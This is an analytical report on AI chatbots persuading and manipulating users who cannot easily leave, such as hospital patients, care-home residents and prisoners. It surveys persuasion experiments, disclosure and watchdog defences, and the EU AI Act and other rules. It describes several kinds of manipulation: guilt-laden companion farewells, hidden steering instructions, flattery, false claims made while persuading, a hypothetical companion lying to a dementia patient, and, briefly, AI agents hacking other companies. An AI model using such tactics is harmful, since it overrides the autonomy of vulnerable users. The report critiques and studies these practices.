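In later experiments, about 3,300 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot and received either a plain or a manipulative farewell. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because people who get a plain farewell do very little afterwards. Those who stayed were mostly curious or annoyed rather than enjoying themselves. The manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

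These experiments measured a few extra minutes of use, not months, and the participants had just met the chatbot. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to ignore "You're leaving already?" Although none of the apps physically stopped anyone from closing them, if Gino had such a companion, he might stay another quarter of an hour out of politeness, and the company would count that time as engagement.

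### Why a company would want to persuade its users

Companion apps profit when people stay longer, and a general assistant can profit by influencing what they buy. Meta AI was free when it arrived in WhatsApp, and Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would spend at least a year adding users before it focused on making money from them. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose which advertisements and posts to show them on its other services, though not in the EU or the UK. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not let advertisers influence the answers.

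That promise matters because people are bad at noticing advertising inside an answer. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues had 179 people use chatbots, some of which included product recommendations in their replies. Many participants did not notice the advertising, and some preferred the replies that contained it. If Marta asks which van to buy and sees a labelled Fiat advertisement under the answer, she can discount it, but she can't do that if Fiat has paid to be in the answer itself and she doesn't know. Targeting is harder to judge, since an advertisement for a debt adviser may be clearly labelled and still appear because she told the assistant she couldn't pay her suppliers.

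Notifications let companies contact people unprompted. Most apps still fill in templates, such as "Order your favourite pizza now". In *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, Agrawal (2026) surveys systems that have a language model write each message for a particular person and moment. His example for a wet Tuesday evening begins, "Rainy evening, your usual spot is still open." The survey reports that such messages got 8 to 14.5 per cent more clicks than fixed templates, but only 1 to 2.5 per cent more than templates that companies had already refined. In the cleanest comparison, the delivery company DoorDash recommended the same item and changed only the wording, and engagement rose by 1.8 per cent.

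These effects are small, and most come from companies' accounts of their own products under different conditions. A small gain is still worth a lot to a company that sends millions of notifications a day. Some of the gain also comes from overcoming people's habit of ignoring repeated messages, which they rely on as a defence. According to Agrawal, clicks on template notifications typically fall by 15 to 25 per cent over 30 days as people learn to ignore them. One system that varied its wording was still getting 18 per cent more engagement than templates after four weeks. Agrawal treats this as an improvement in quality, which it is for a reminder that someone wants. But it means that Marta, who has learned not to notice the pizza messages, has to start refusing them again. Dorothy's ninth breakfast message would also be harder to ignore if the hospital rewrote it every morning.

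Agrawal does recognise a limit. Citing Susser and colleagues, he argues that telling users "Only 1 left!" when the warehouse is full is manipulation. A company that rewards its model only for clicks should expect it to produce such messages, because false urgency works. He also reports that Instagram got a better click rate by sending fewer, more varied notifications, so a company sometimes benefits from interrupting its users less.

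Software can also rewrite messages that other people have sent. In December 2024, Apple's notification summaries showed a false headline, attributed to the BBC, saying that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month. Nobody was trying to persuade readers, but they had no reason to doubt a headline that appeared under the BBC's name.

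### Four remedies, and whether people use them

An off switch would solve Marta's problem at almost no cost to Meta, and people use off switches when they are shown them. In 2021 Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The analytics firm Flurry found in early counts that only about 12 per cent of users worldwide said yes. iPhone owners could already limit tracking in the settings, but far fewer had done so. An off switch for Meta AI would therefore do much more good if people were asked on the first day whether they wanted the assistant than if the switch were in a menu. It would not help Gino, who wants an assistant.

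Data portability, the ability to take one's data to another service, would let Marta move a year of conversations about her business to a competing assistant, so it wouldn't have to start from nothing. Europeans have had a legal right to move much of their personal data since 2018, but there is little sign that many people use it to change services. Portability can't move her contacts, because they have to agree to switch. To keep messaging them from another app, she needs *interoperability*, which lets people on different apps message each other. EU law now requires it of WhatsApp, and in November 2025 Meta announced that European users would be able to chat with people on two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Marta could in principle move to BirdyChat and still hear from her customers, but each customer would have to turn the feature on first.

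The European Commission's order protects the choice of assistant. The best evidence on the effect of such a choice comes from search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Google users to choose a search engine, and Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of them wanted to keep it, and when they changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. So a list of assistants would probably leave most people with the one they already know, while whoever sets the default, who in Gino's case could just as well be Marta, decides for many of the rest.

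Separating advice from sales is the only one of the four that doesn't require users to do anything, such as read a label or change a setting. From 2013, Britain barred financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investments they recommended, and a review for the regulator found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell. An equivalent rule for assistants would ban anyone from paying to affect their answers and ban the company from training them to increase sales. OpenAI's promise covers the first part. An outsider would have to check that the company was keeping to it, because Gino can't tell from the answer about his tablets whether anyone has paid to influence it.

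## What experiments show about AI persuasion and defences against it

Most people seem to do little better than Gino at spotting an answer that someone has paid to influence. In the shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2 per cent of participants chose a sponsored product after talking to a chatbot instructed to promote it, compared with 22.4 per cent when the sponsored products appeared in ordinary search results. When another chatbot put the sponsored products first without arguing for them, the figure was 26.8 per cent, so most of the difference came from what the promoting chatbot said. Fewer than a quarter of the people it steered noticed any bias.

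### How far one conversation moves people

Most of the larger experiments are about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position. People who talked to the leading models of early 2025 moved roughly 9 to 12 points further towards the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For two of these models, conversations were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

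Giving the models a participant's opinions, or details such as age and party, helped surprisingly little, adding less than half a point on average. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised the shift in opinion from 8.3 points to 10.6. Training also helped. The researchers built a second model to predict which of several draft replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of a small model that can run on a laptop. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a far larger commercial model. A hospital that rewarded its assistant for enrolments would be doing something similar, perhaps without thinking of it as training in persuasion.

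Views about candidates are harder to shift. For a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues had people chat with a bot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and compared their ratings of the candidates before and after. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans chatted for about six minutes, and ratings moved by roughly 2 to 4 points out of 100. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was not huge but substantially more than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

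In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied manipulation more directly. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use particular manipulative techniques, and others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read information cards that were also one-sided, so any difference between the groups comes from talking to the model and not just from hearing one side.

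The model changed people's beliefs and their behaviour in tasks that included committing money. But results from one country or subject area did not reliably carry over to another, and the number of manipulative techniques the model used did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. So Dorothy's hospital could not show that its assistant has little influence by counting the guilt trips in its messages.

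Irene's companion speaks, and an October 2026 study suggests that this kind of influence also works aloud. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 British adults rate on an 11-point scale whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. When the model was instructed to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, people moved 0.96 points towards that view. When it took the opposite side, they moved 0.38 points the other way. Nobody had told the model to persuade people, and even with no assigned view it moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

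The model flattered nearly everyone. Flattery made people feel that the model agreed with them and even that it was persuasive, but the researchers found no link between flattery and how much people's opinions changed. So a warm voice may keep Irene talking without being the reason she changes her mind. The researchers measured opinions right after the conversation and not again later.

### Many facts, some of them false

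If flattery and personal details have so little effect, the arguments themselves probably account for most of the persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. The systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In a test where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the systems raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a control group, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

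Without those limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Rational persuasion would require people to examine those claims, but nobody can examine that many in a quarter of an hour. Participants could not reliably recognise the false ones, and their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

The most persuasive instructions also tended to make the models less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 per cent of the time under other instructions, but only 62 per cent when told to rely on facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. It is reassuring that persuasion does not seem to require false claims, but this does not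 help Dorothy, who can't look anything up to check what she is told.

### What is left afterwards

The effect of a single conversation fades slowly. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the figure at about a third for the voters in Lin's study. When the researchers who compared AI with debaters and canvassers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

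The remaining effect of 1.9 points is small for someone who had one chat and left, but the assistant over Dorothy's bed can renew the effect every morning.

The nearest test of this is a field experiment from November 2026. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built assistant. After four weeks, some of the assistants ran for eight weeks with a hidden instruction to argue against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

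Eight weeks of hints moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them ten times as far. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the hints' effects accumulated.

This is good news for Marta, who decides what she asks her phone about. The assistants had few openings. They mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never saw it mentioned. Dorothy's assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening, because the hospital puts the subject on the breakfast screen. But the lack of openings may not fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, and were no more persuaded.

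People also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which Velez and colleagues see as a commercial risk for any company that tries this. Dorothy's hospital does not face that risk with her, because she cannot switch the system off.

In another trial, researchers told people to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days, the length of Dorothy's stay. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that such support shifts people's preferences even when they have not chosen it. This suggests that conversations can influence people who would not have started them, although these participants had agreed to join a trial.

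### Saying what the chatbot is for

The simplest protection is a label saying that the speaker is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested one on 1,500 British adults who were talking to a persuasive chatbot about policy. Participants' views moved by practically the same amount with a prominent label (13.1 points) as without one (12.6 points). The label gave them no new information, since at least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot.

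A third group saw the label and a card that revealed the chatbot's aim and quoted its instructions. They shifted by only 6.3 points, argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. The card also revealed that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, which would make most people suspicious, so a milder notice such as "This assistant recommends rehabilitation" might have less effect.

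General warnings can work about as well as warnings that name the chatbot's side. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The warnings cut the change in people's views by about 48 per cent without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. The reduction in persuasion fits the finding in the title of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

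Other results are less encouraging. Nature Asia notes that the voters in Lin's study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot argue with Americans who believed conspiracy theories. Telling them in advance that it would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. Only forbidding the chatbot to use facts and arguments weakened it substantially.

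The difference may be due to the topic. Many conspiracy theories are clearly false, and good evidence against them is still good when the listener is suspicious. Housing policy has reasonable arguments on both sides, so it matters more whether the listener trusts the speaker to present them fairly. If this is right, disclosure makes a one-sided speaker lose more persuasive power than an accurate one, which is roughly what one would want. None of these studies tested this directly, though, and only 132 people received advance notice about the conspiracy chatbot.

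Dorothy's choice looks more like housing policy than a conspiracy theory, so a notice about the hospital's aim would probably help her on the first morning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of such notices may weaken as people get used to them, and by the third week Dorothy may have stopped paying attention to hers. She also depends on the hospital to describe its aim honestly. Irene's problem is more basic, because a warning can't help her if she forgets it within an hour.

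### A dog that barks at manipulation

A separate program could monitor the conversation and warn the user when necessary. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built one for a web browser, with an animated dog that alerts users when the chatbot flatters them, favours a brand or slips in something they did not ask for. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics.

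People followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations without alerts and 53.7 per cent when alerted at the moment of manipulation. Neither explaining the tricks beforehand nor making people type a response to each alert helped significantly. Having to type responses may have annoyed them.

The alerts worked without making people more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80 per cent flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the groups did not differ significantly in reported awareness. Perhaps the dog made people generally more cautious. People who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative recommendations and reported less awareness. These correlations were modest, and with about 30 people in each group, the study needs repeating. If the pattern holds, Dorothy's hospital shouldn't rely on a survey asking patients whether they felt manipulated,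 because the patients most affected may be the most satisfied.

A watchdog suits captive users in one way, since it needs no alternative service and could run separately from the assistant it monitors. But Dorothy can't install anything on the screen over her bed. The hospital would have to allow the watchdog, and someone else would have to control it, because otherwise the hospital could turn down the alerts about its own programme. Even with the watchdog, people followed more than half of the bad advice. Studies of computer security have found that people learn to ignore repeated warnings, though varying the warnings' appearance slows this.

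### What repetition could do

None of these experiments shows what happens when a persuasive system raises the same subject every day with someone who can't leave. A small model can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose each session moves Dorothy's view of the programme by *s* points on a 100-point scale, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift lasts until the next session. After two sessions her view has moved by *s* + *rs*, and over many sessions the total approaches

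*s* / (1 − *r*).

If *s* is 2 and *r* is 0.8, the long-run shift is 10 points, five times the effect of one session. The shift reaches 6.7 points after five breakfasts and 8.9 after ten. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. The long-run shift would be 4 points if *r* were 0.5 and 40 points if *r* were 0.95.

Taking *r* from the follow-up studies gives a total that is hard to believe. If about 40 per cent of an effect survives a month and it fades at a steady rate, roughly 97 per cent survives each day, so two points a day would eventually add up to more than 60. The model's most likely error is its assumption that every session is equally strong. If people are persuaded mostly by facts, the ninth breakfast message should have much less effect than the first, because it contains no new facts. Dorothy may also get annoyed and start arguing back. However, unlike a leaflet, a chatbot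 can find a new argument every morning.

The model also assumes that attitude shifts fade at a steady rate and that shifts from separate sessions add up. Neither assumption has been tested, and the field experiment gives some reason to doubt the second. The model covers only changes of mind. Dorothy might sign the form because she is tired of being asked, without thinking any better of the programme, and an attitude scale would not detect this.

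The model is useful for comparing protections. A warning that halves *s* cuts the long-run shift from 10 points to 5, but if Dorothy stops reading it after a week, the shift rises back towards 10. An opposing source that pushes equally hard in every session reduces the shift to zero, while one that is half as strong reduces it to 5 points.

### Hearing the other side

An opposing source therefore looks like the best protection in theory, but it has the least evidence to support it. None of these experiments presented both sides to the same person and then measured whether the effects cancelled out.

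The voice study suggests that it will be hard to make two opposing chatbots equally persuasive. Frantzi and colleagues had the same model argue two opposing positions, and one moved people more than twice as far as the other. When the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons given by 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it. When it argued the other side, it did so for only 24.5 per cent and tended to change the subject with the rest. Good arguments for that side may be scarcer, or the model's training may have left it worse at making them. A second chatbot told to argue for going home could be weak in the same way, and Dorothy would conclude that the case for going home was poor. A physiotherapist who does home visits would be a safer choice than a second chatbot.

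Cancelling out the assistant's persuasion with an opposing voice is not always the right goal either. If the assistant tells Dorothy to keep her weight off her left leg, she doesn't need an equally persuasive voice telling her to stand on it. When she is choosing between two reasonable options, she needs to hear the best case for each and have some time without hearing either.

### Why captive people are missing from the data

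The people in these experiments had volunteered and could stop. Most talked to a chatbot for six to fifteen minutes. Many had passed tests that some captive users would fail. The large British experiments turned away people who did badly on a writing exercise, and several American ones excluded those who failed attention checks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which followed 47 people for about two weeks, nobody reported a history of mental disorder or head injury. None of these studies set out to test people with dementia or people confined to a ward or cell, and neither did the physiotherapy study or the goodbye experiments.

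It isn't obvious whether the missing data would show more persuasion or less. Dorothy might trust a hospital's assistant more than a stranger's chatbot, and she would spend more time with it out of boredom. Hannah might believe nothing that comes from the ward. Irene might forget an argument before it had any effect, or forget her reasons for rejecting it.

Research ethics limits what experiments can show about AI persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing participants real harm is indefensible, so they used small stakes as a proxy for larger ones. Captive people are harder still to study, because participants have a right to withdraw. If a researcher gives Luis a button that ends the conversation, and he can press it without penalty, she has restored the exit whose absence she wanted to study. The special rules on research with prisoners and with people who lack capacity would stop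 her from simply leaving the button out. Researchers also usually explain any deception afterwards, but Irene might forget the explanation and keep the false belief.

Institutions can put persuasive systems in front of the same people without calling it research. A more acceptable study would randomise a protection against these systems and leave the persuasion unchanged. For example, a hospital whose system already recommends rehabilitation to patients at breakfast could add a mute button on a randomly chosen half of its wards, and on the rest three months later. It could then compare how many patients enrol on wards with and without the button, and ask patients a month after they get home whether they would make the same choice again.

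## Rules already in force for AI influence

A hospital ought to check whether its breakfast messages are legal before it tests a mute button for them. In the European Union, that depends partly on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, and the first two concern influence. Both bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. They apply to the company that supplies a system and to the institution that uses it.

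Point (a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Point (b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines.

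### Which techniques, and whose vulnerability?

Subliminal techniques work without the person's awareness, as when a video flashes an image too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. These factors could well include being stuck in bed.

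This part of the law is broader than most philosophers' definitions of manipulation. It can cover influence that people see but cannot resist, so an open guilt trip may qualify. It also doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. Managers whose assistant learned by itself to mention patients' daughters can't defend themselves by saying they never told it to use guilt.

Whether point (b) applies depends on who the person is. The European Commission explains that older people may qualify because of reduced cognitive capacity, even without dementia, and that disability means a long-term impairment. One of its examples is an assistive robot that forces an older person into activities against her will and seriously damages her mental health. Irene qualifies on both grounds. It is unclear whether Dorothy qualifies, because she is seventy-one but sharp in the mornings, and a pelvic injury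 that heals within months is probably not a long-term impairment.

A "specific" social or economic situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty. Temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status may also count. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. Luis could make a good argument that being a prisoner is a legal status that makes him unusually vulnerable, but prisoners are not among the examples, and the narrow interpretation weakens his case. If the argument failed, he could still rely on point (a), which has no list of groups but requires one of the banned techniques.

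### Distorted behaviour and significant harm

Under point (a), the system must distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing" the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission says that an informed decision requires knowing the available options and the risks and benefits of each. It also borrows from EU consumer law the principle that accurate information can mislead if presented in a distorting way. An assistant that describes the rehabilitation programme truthfully but never mentions the free home visits could therefore meet this condition. Point (b) doesn't require this impairment, because vulnerable people may already find it harder to make an informed decision.

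Most messages to someone in Dorothy's position would not meet the harm requirement. The main kinds of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Authorities consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Short-lived and reversible effects usually count for less, unless they happen often.

One example in the guidelines is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to make people stop smoking. The European Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The Commission doesn't say whether the smokers agreed to this. Elsewhere the guidelines require explicit consent when doctors use subliminal techniques in treatment, so the example probably doesn't make secret treatment lawful. But it suggests that Article 5 barely covers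 hidden influence that is good for people.

That is odd if the two bans are meant to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes. Tricking Dorothy into a good programme overrides her decision just as much as tricking her into a bad one. Still, there is a case for the threshold, because companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such a fine would be absurd for a pushy reminder to do stretching exercises, and without a harm test companies would struggle to tell which reminders were safe to send.

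### One message to Irene and one to Luis

The AI Act doesn't apply to Irene's English care home, so suppose the home is in Ireland. At five o'clock she asks to go home, and her companion answers, "Frank's coming after tea, so you'd better wait here for him." Three of the four conditions look easy to meet, because the statement is false, Irene is old and disabled, and the statement leads her to sit down again.

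Harm is harder to show, because the home will point out that Irene is calmer. If she spends every evening at the window waiting for Frank and grows more upset, the night staff's notes may contain enough evidence. But a lie that works leaves almost no evidence, because Irene stops asking to leave and nobody passes on her objection to being kept there. Loss of liberty is also not among the main kinds of harm in the guidelines. The ban is therefore more likely to cover a lie that distresses her than one that works.

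Suppose Luis's prison is also in the EU, where the Act covers systems that authorities use to carry out criminal sentences. His chatbot tells him, "Thinking Ahead helps people make calmer decisions, and there's a place for you on Monday." This is true, but the chatbot doesn't mention the plumbing course with the two-week waiting list, because the prison wants to fill Thinking Ahead.

The omission might count as misleading, since Luis can't make an informed choice between courses if he has heard of only one. But it would be very hard to prove that it harmed him, because he spends twelve weeks on a decent course and comes out slightly better at controlling his temper. Suppose the plumbing course would have raised a man's chance of finding work after release from 40 to 50 per cent, and the chatbot steers 200 men away from it. About 20 of them will be out of work as a result, but none can show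 that he is one of the 20.

An authority could try to add these losses together, because the number of people affected helps determine whether harm is significant. But the European Commission also says that the effect on each individual must be material and significant. The chatbot gave each of the 200 a one in ten chance of losing a job he might otherwise have had. A regulator could reasonably doubt that this makes serious harm to Luis "reasonably likely". One-sided selection of true information thus escapes the ban even when it does a lot of damage overall, as long as the damage to each person is small enough.

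### Nobody seems to have used the bans yet

National authorities are responsible for enforcing Article 5 against most AI systems, but they were slow to start. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted in March 2026 that only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the EU's list of national contact points, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026, and left points (a) and (b) unchanged. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it also postponed the separate rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems built into regulated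 products.

Enforcement has since become more serious, but not on influence. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the EU added 38 people to its AI Office that summer and listed "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks of AI. The case that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the Act's first test, in October, concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other companies, not persuasion. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. No authority appears to have announced a decision under point (a) or (b) by early December 2026.

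ChatGPT also became the first AI chatbot on an EU list of digital services that face stricter legal scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Very large online platforms and search engines have to assess and reduce their systemic risks. Because these duties depend on a service's size, they will never apply to a bedside assistant with 300 patients, even if it is those patients' only source of information.

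The enforcement rules allow anyone with grounds to suspect a violation to complain, which helps captive people. Luis's sister, for example, could complain for him if he sent her a printout. But each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined at all, so in some countries a regulator might be able to fine the company that supplied the chatbot but not the prison that told it which course to promote.

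### Companions in California, New York and China

Other governments have written rules specifically for chatbots that act like people. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers *companion chatbots*, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the company must make clear that it isn't. The company must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

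People harmed by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). This is an advantage over the AI Act, at least for people who know that something has gone wrong and can find a lawyer.

The California law would do little for Irene. It requires repeated reminders only for minors, and a single notice doesn't help her if she forgets it. New York's law on companions is better for her because it requires reminders for adults too. Neither law covers what the companion may try to talk her into. An early version of California's law, SB 243, would have restricted design that rewards users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

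Dorothy's assistant and Luis's chatbot would probably fall outside SB 243. The law exempts chatbots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations, and neither of these is designed to be a companion. The exemption makes sense for a chatbot that tracks parcels. It makes less sense for a hospital's assistant, which is also a kind of customer service, because patients can't switch it off.

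China has gone further. In December 2025, ahead of the 2026 measures, its internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI. Under the draft, companies could not make psychological control or dependence a design goal, or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It banned services that imitate an older user's relatives, so a companion could not have pretended to be Frank.

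The draft also required companies offering emotional companionship to provide an easy way to end the conversation, and barred them from obstructing anyone who wanted to leave. Companion apps that answered a goodbye with guilt or a tempting selfie would have had to stop doing so. This is the closest any of these governments came to regulating exit, but it covers ending a conversation, not finding another source. Irene can end the conversation only if she remembers that she can, and Dorothy could close the chat but would still have nobody else to ask about physiotherapy.

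### Vulnerability as a situation

All of these laws except New York's give extra protection to users in certain groups. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) argues that group membership is the wrong way to decide who needs protection. A list of vulnerable groups can never be complete, and a diagnosis or a divorce can make someone newly vulnerable. Lists also stigmatise people who are on them but don't need help. The paper gives the example of a 78-year-old user who lives alone with heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the rules for old, ill and isolated people conflict, it isn't clear which a chatbot should follow.

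They also reject the opposite approach, uniform restriction. A chatbot that refuses to discuss anything emotional with anyone takes support away from people who benefit from it, and some of them will move to less regulated products. Removing warm language doesn't solve the problem either, because a cold chatbot that is always available can also make someone dependent.

Xu and colleagues propose that rules should apply to a *vulnerability situation*, a combination of the user's condition, the subject, the developing relationship, and the institutional and technical setting. The five types they describe, which can overlap, are physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy and relational. Belonging to a vulnerable group still raises the starting level of protection, which they think is essential for children, but it doesn't determine the level of protection on its own.

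Their account fits Dorothy much better than Article 5 does. They place anyone "whose only available source on a consequential matter is the system" in the cognitive situation, whatever their age or health. Their autonomy situation covers influence through framing, the order of options and "gentle repetition", even if the system says nothing false. In that situation, they say, a system should make alternatives visible, should not present its recommendation as the caring choice, and should never treat agreement as authorisation. Under these requirements, the assistant would have to tell Dorothy about the home visits without anyone first proving that she had been harmed.

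The proposal is less convincing about how a system would recognise the situation. Xu and colleagues want it to use cues from the conversation, but concede that current systems can't reliably do everything the framework asks. The system won't learn from Dorothy's messages about breakfast and X-rays that her phone is broken. The hospital knows that, or could find out by asking her on the first day, so making the hospital responsible would be more sensible.

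They also want each assessment to expire with the situation, so that a system doesn't permanently label someone as fragile. That is right for a bad night or a moment of panic. But Dorothy will lack other sources for four weeks and Luis for years, and the system should not have to establish this again every morning. The hospital could avoid labeling Dorothy by recording the lack of sources as a fact about the ward.

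### What developers tell their models

Hospitals usually build their assistants on models from other companies, some of which publish rules for how their models should behave. These rules affect every conversation, including those no regulator sees, though they are not laws. Anthropic calls its rules for the Claude models a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, several times in 2025.

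Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution rules out white lies and says that creating a false impression through true statements or selective framing is also deception. If Irene's companion ran on Claude and followed these rules, it would not tell her that Frank was on his way, even if the care home asked it to.

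At the end of 2025, the Model Spec instructed the model not to steer users to pursue its own agenda, and counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering. In Dorothy's case, though, the agenda is the hospital's, so other parts of the document are more useful to her. By default, the model should not withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding, and OpenAI said it would not allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

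Both companies let business customers substantially restrict a model. Anthropic's rules allow a customer to rename Claude, limit it to certain tasks and bar it from certain subjects, often without explaining why, if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. Customers may not turn Claude against its users, for example by having it use false urgency or threats. OpenAI likewise allowed customers to keep a model on topic, but said that customers should not interfere with users' right to seek information.

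These rules are stricter than Article 5 in that they apply to misleading selection whether or not anyone can prove harm. Unlike the law, though, they are limited by the information the model has. If the hospital loads the programme's brochure into the assistant but leaves out the leaflet on home visits, the assistant can answer every question truthfully and still give Dorothy a one-sided picture, because the hospital made the selection before the conversation began. The hospital could also choose a freely downloadable model whose developer has no such rules.

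### "I can't help with that here"

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Business customers can't remove this protection. OpenAI also wanted its model to say openly when it was declining a request instead of quietly giving a worse answer.

This works well for most people. If an airline's chatbot tells Marta that it can't discuss rival airlines, she opens another website. The airline keeps its chatbot on topic, and Marta loses perhaps ten seconds. The rule is a sensible compromise between the business and the user because leaving is so easy.

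Dorothy has nowhere to take her question. If she asks about physiotherapy at home and the assistant replies that it can't help with that here, she has learned something useful, which is that the hospital doesn't want it to discuss the subject. She can mention this to a nurse, but the nurse works for the same hospital, may not know about the home visits, and may have been told to fill places on the programme. Luis would have to ask an officer, and Irene might forget the answer before anyone came.

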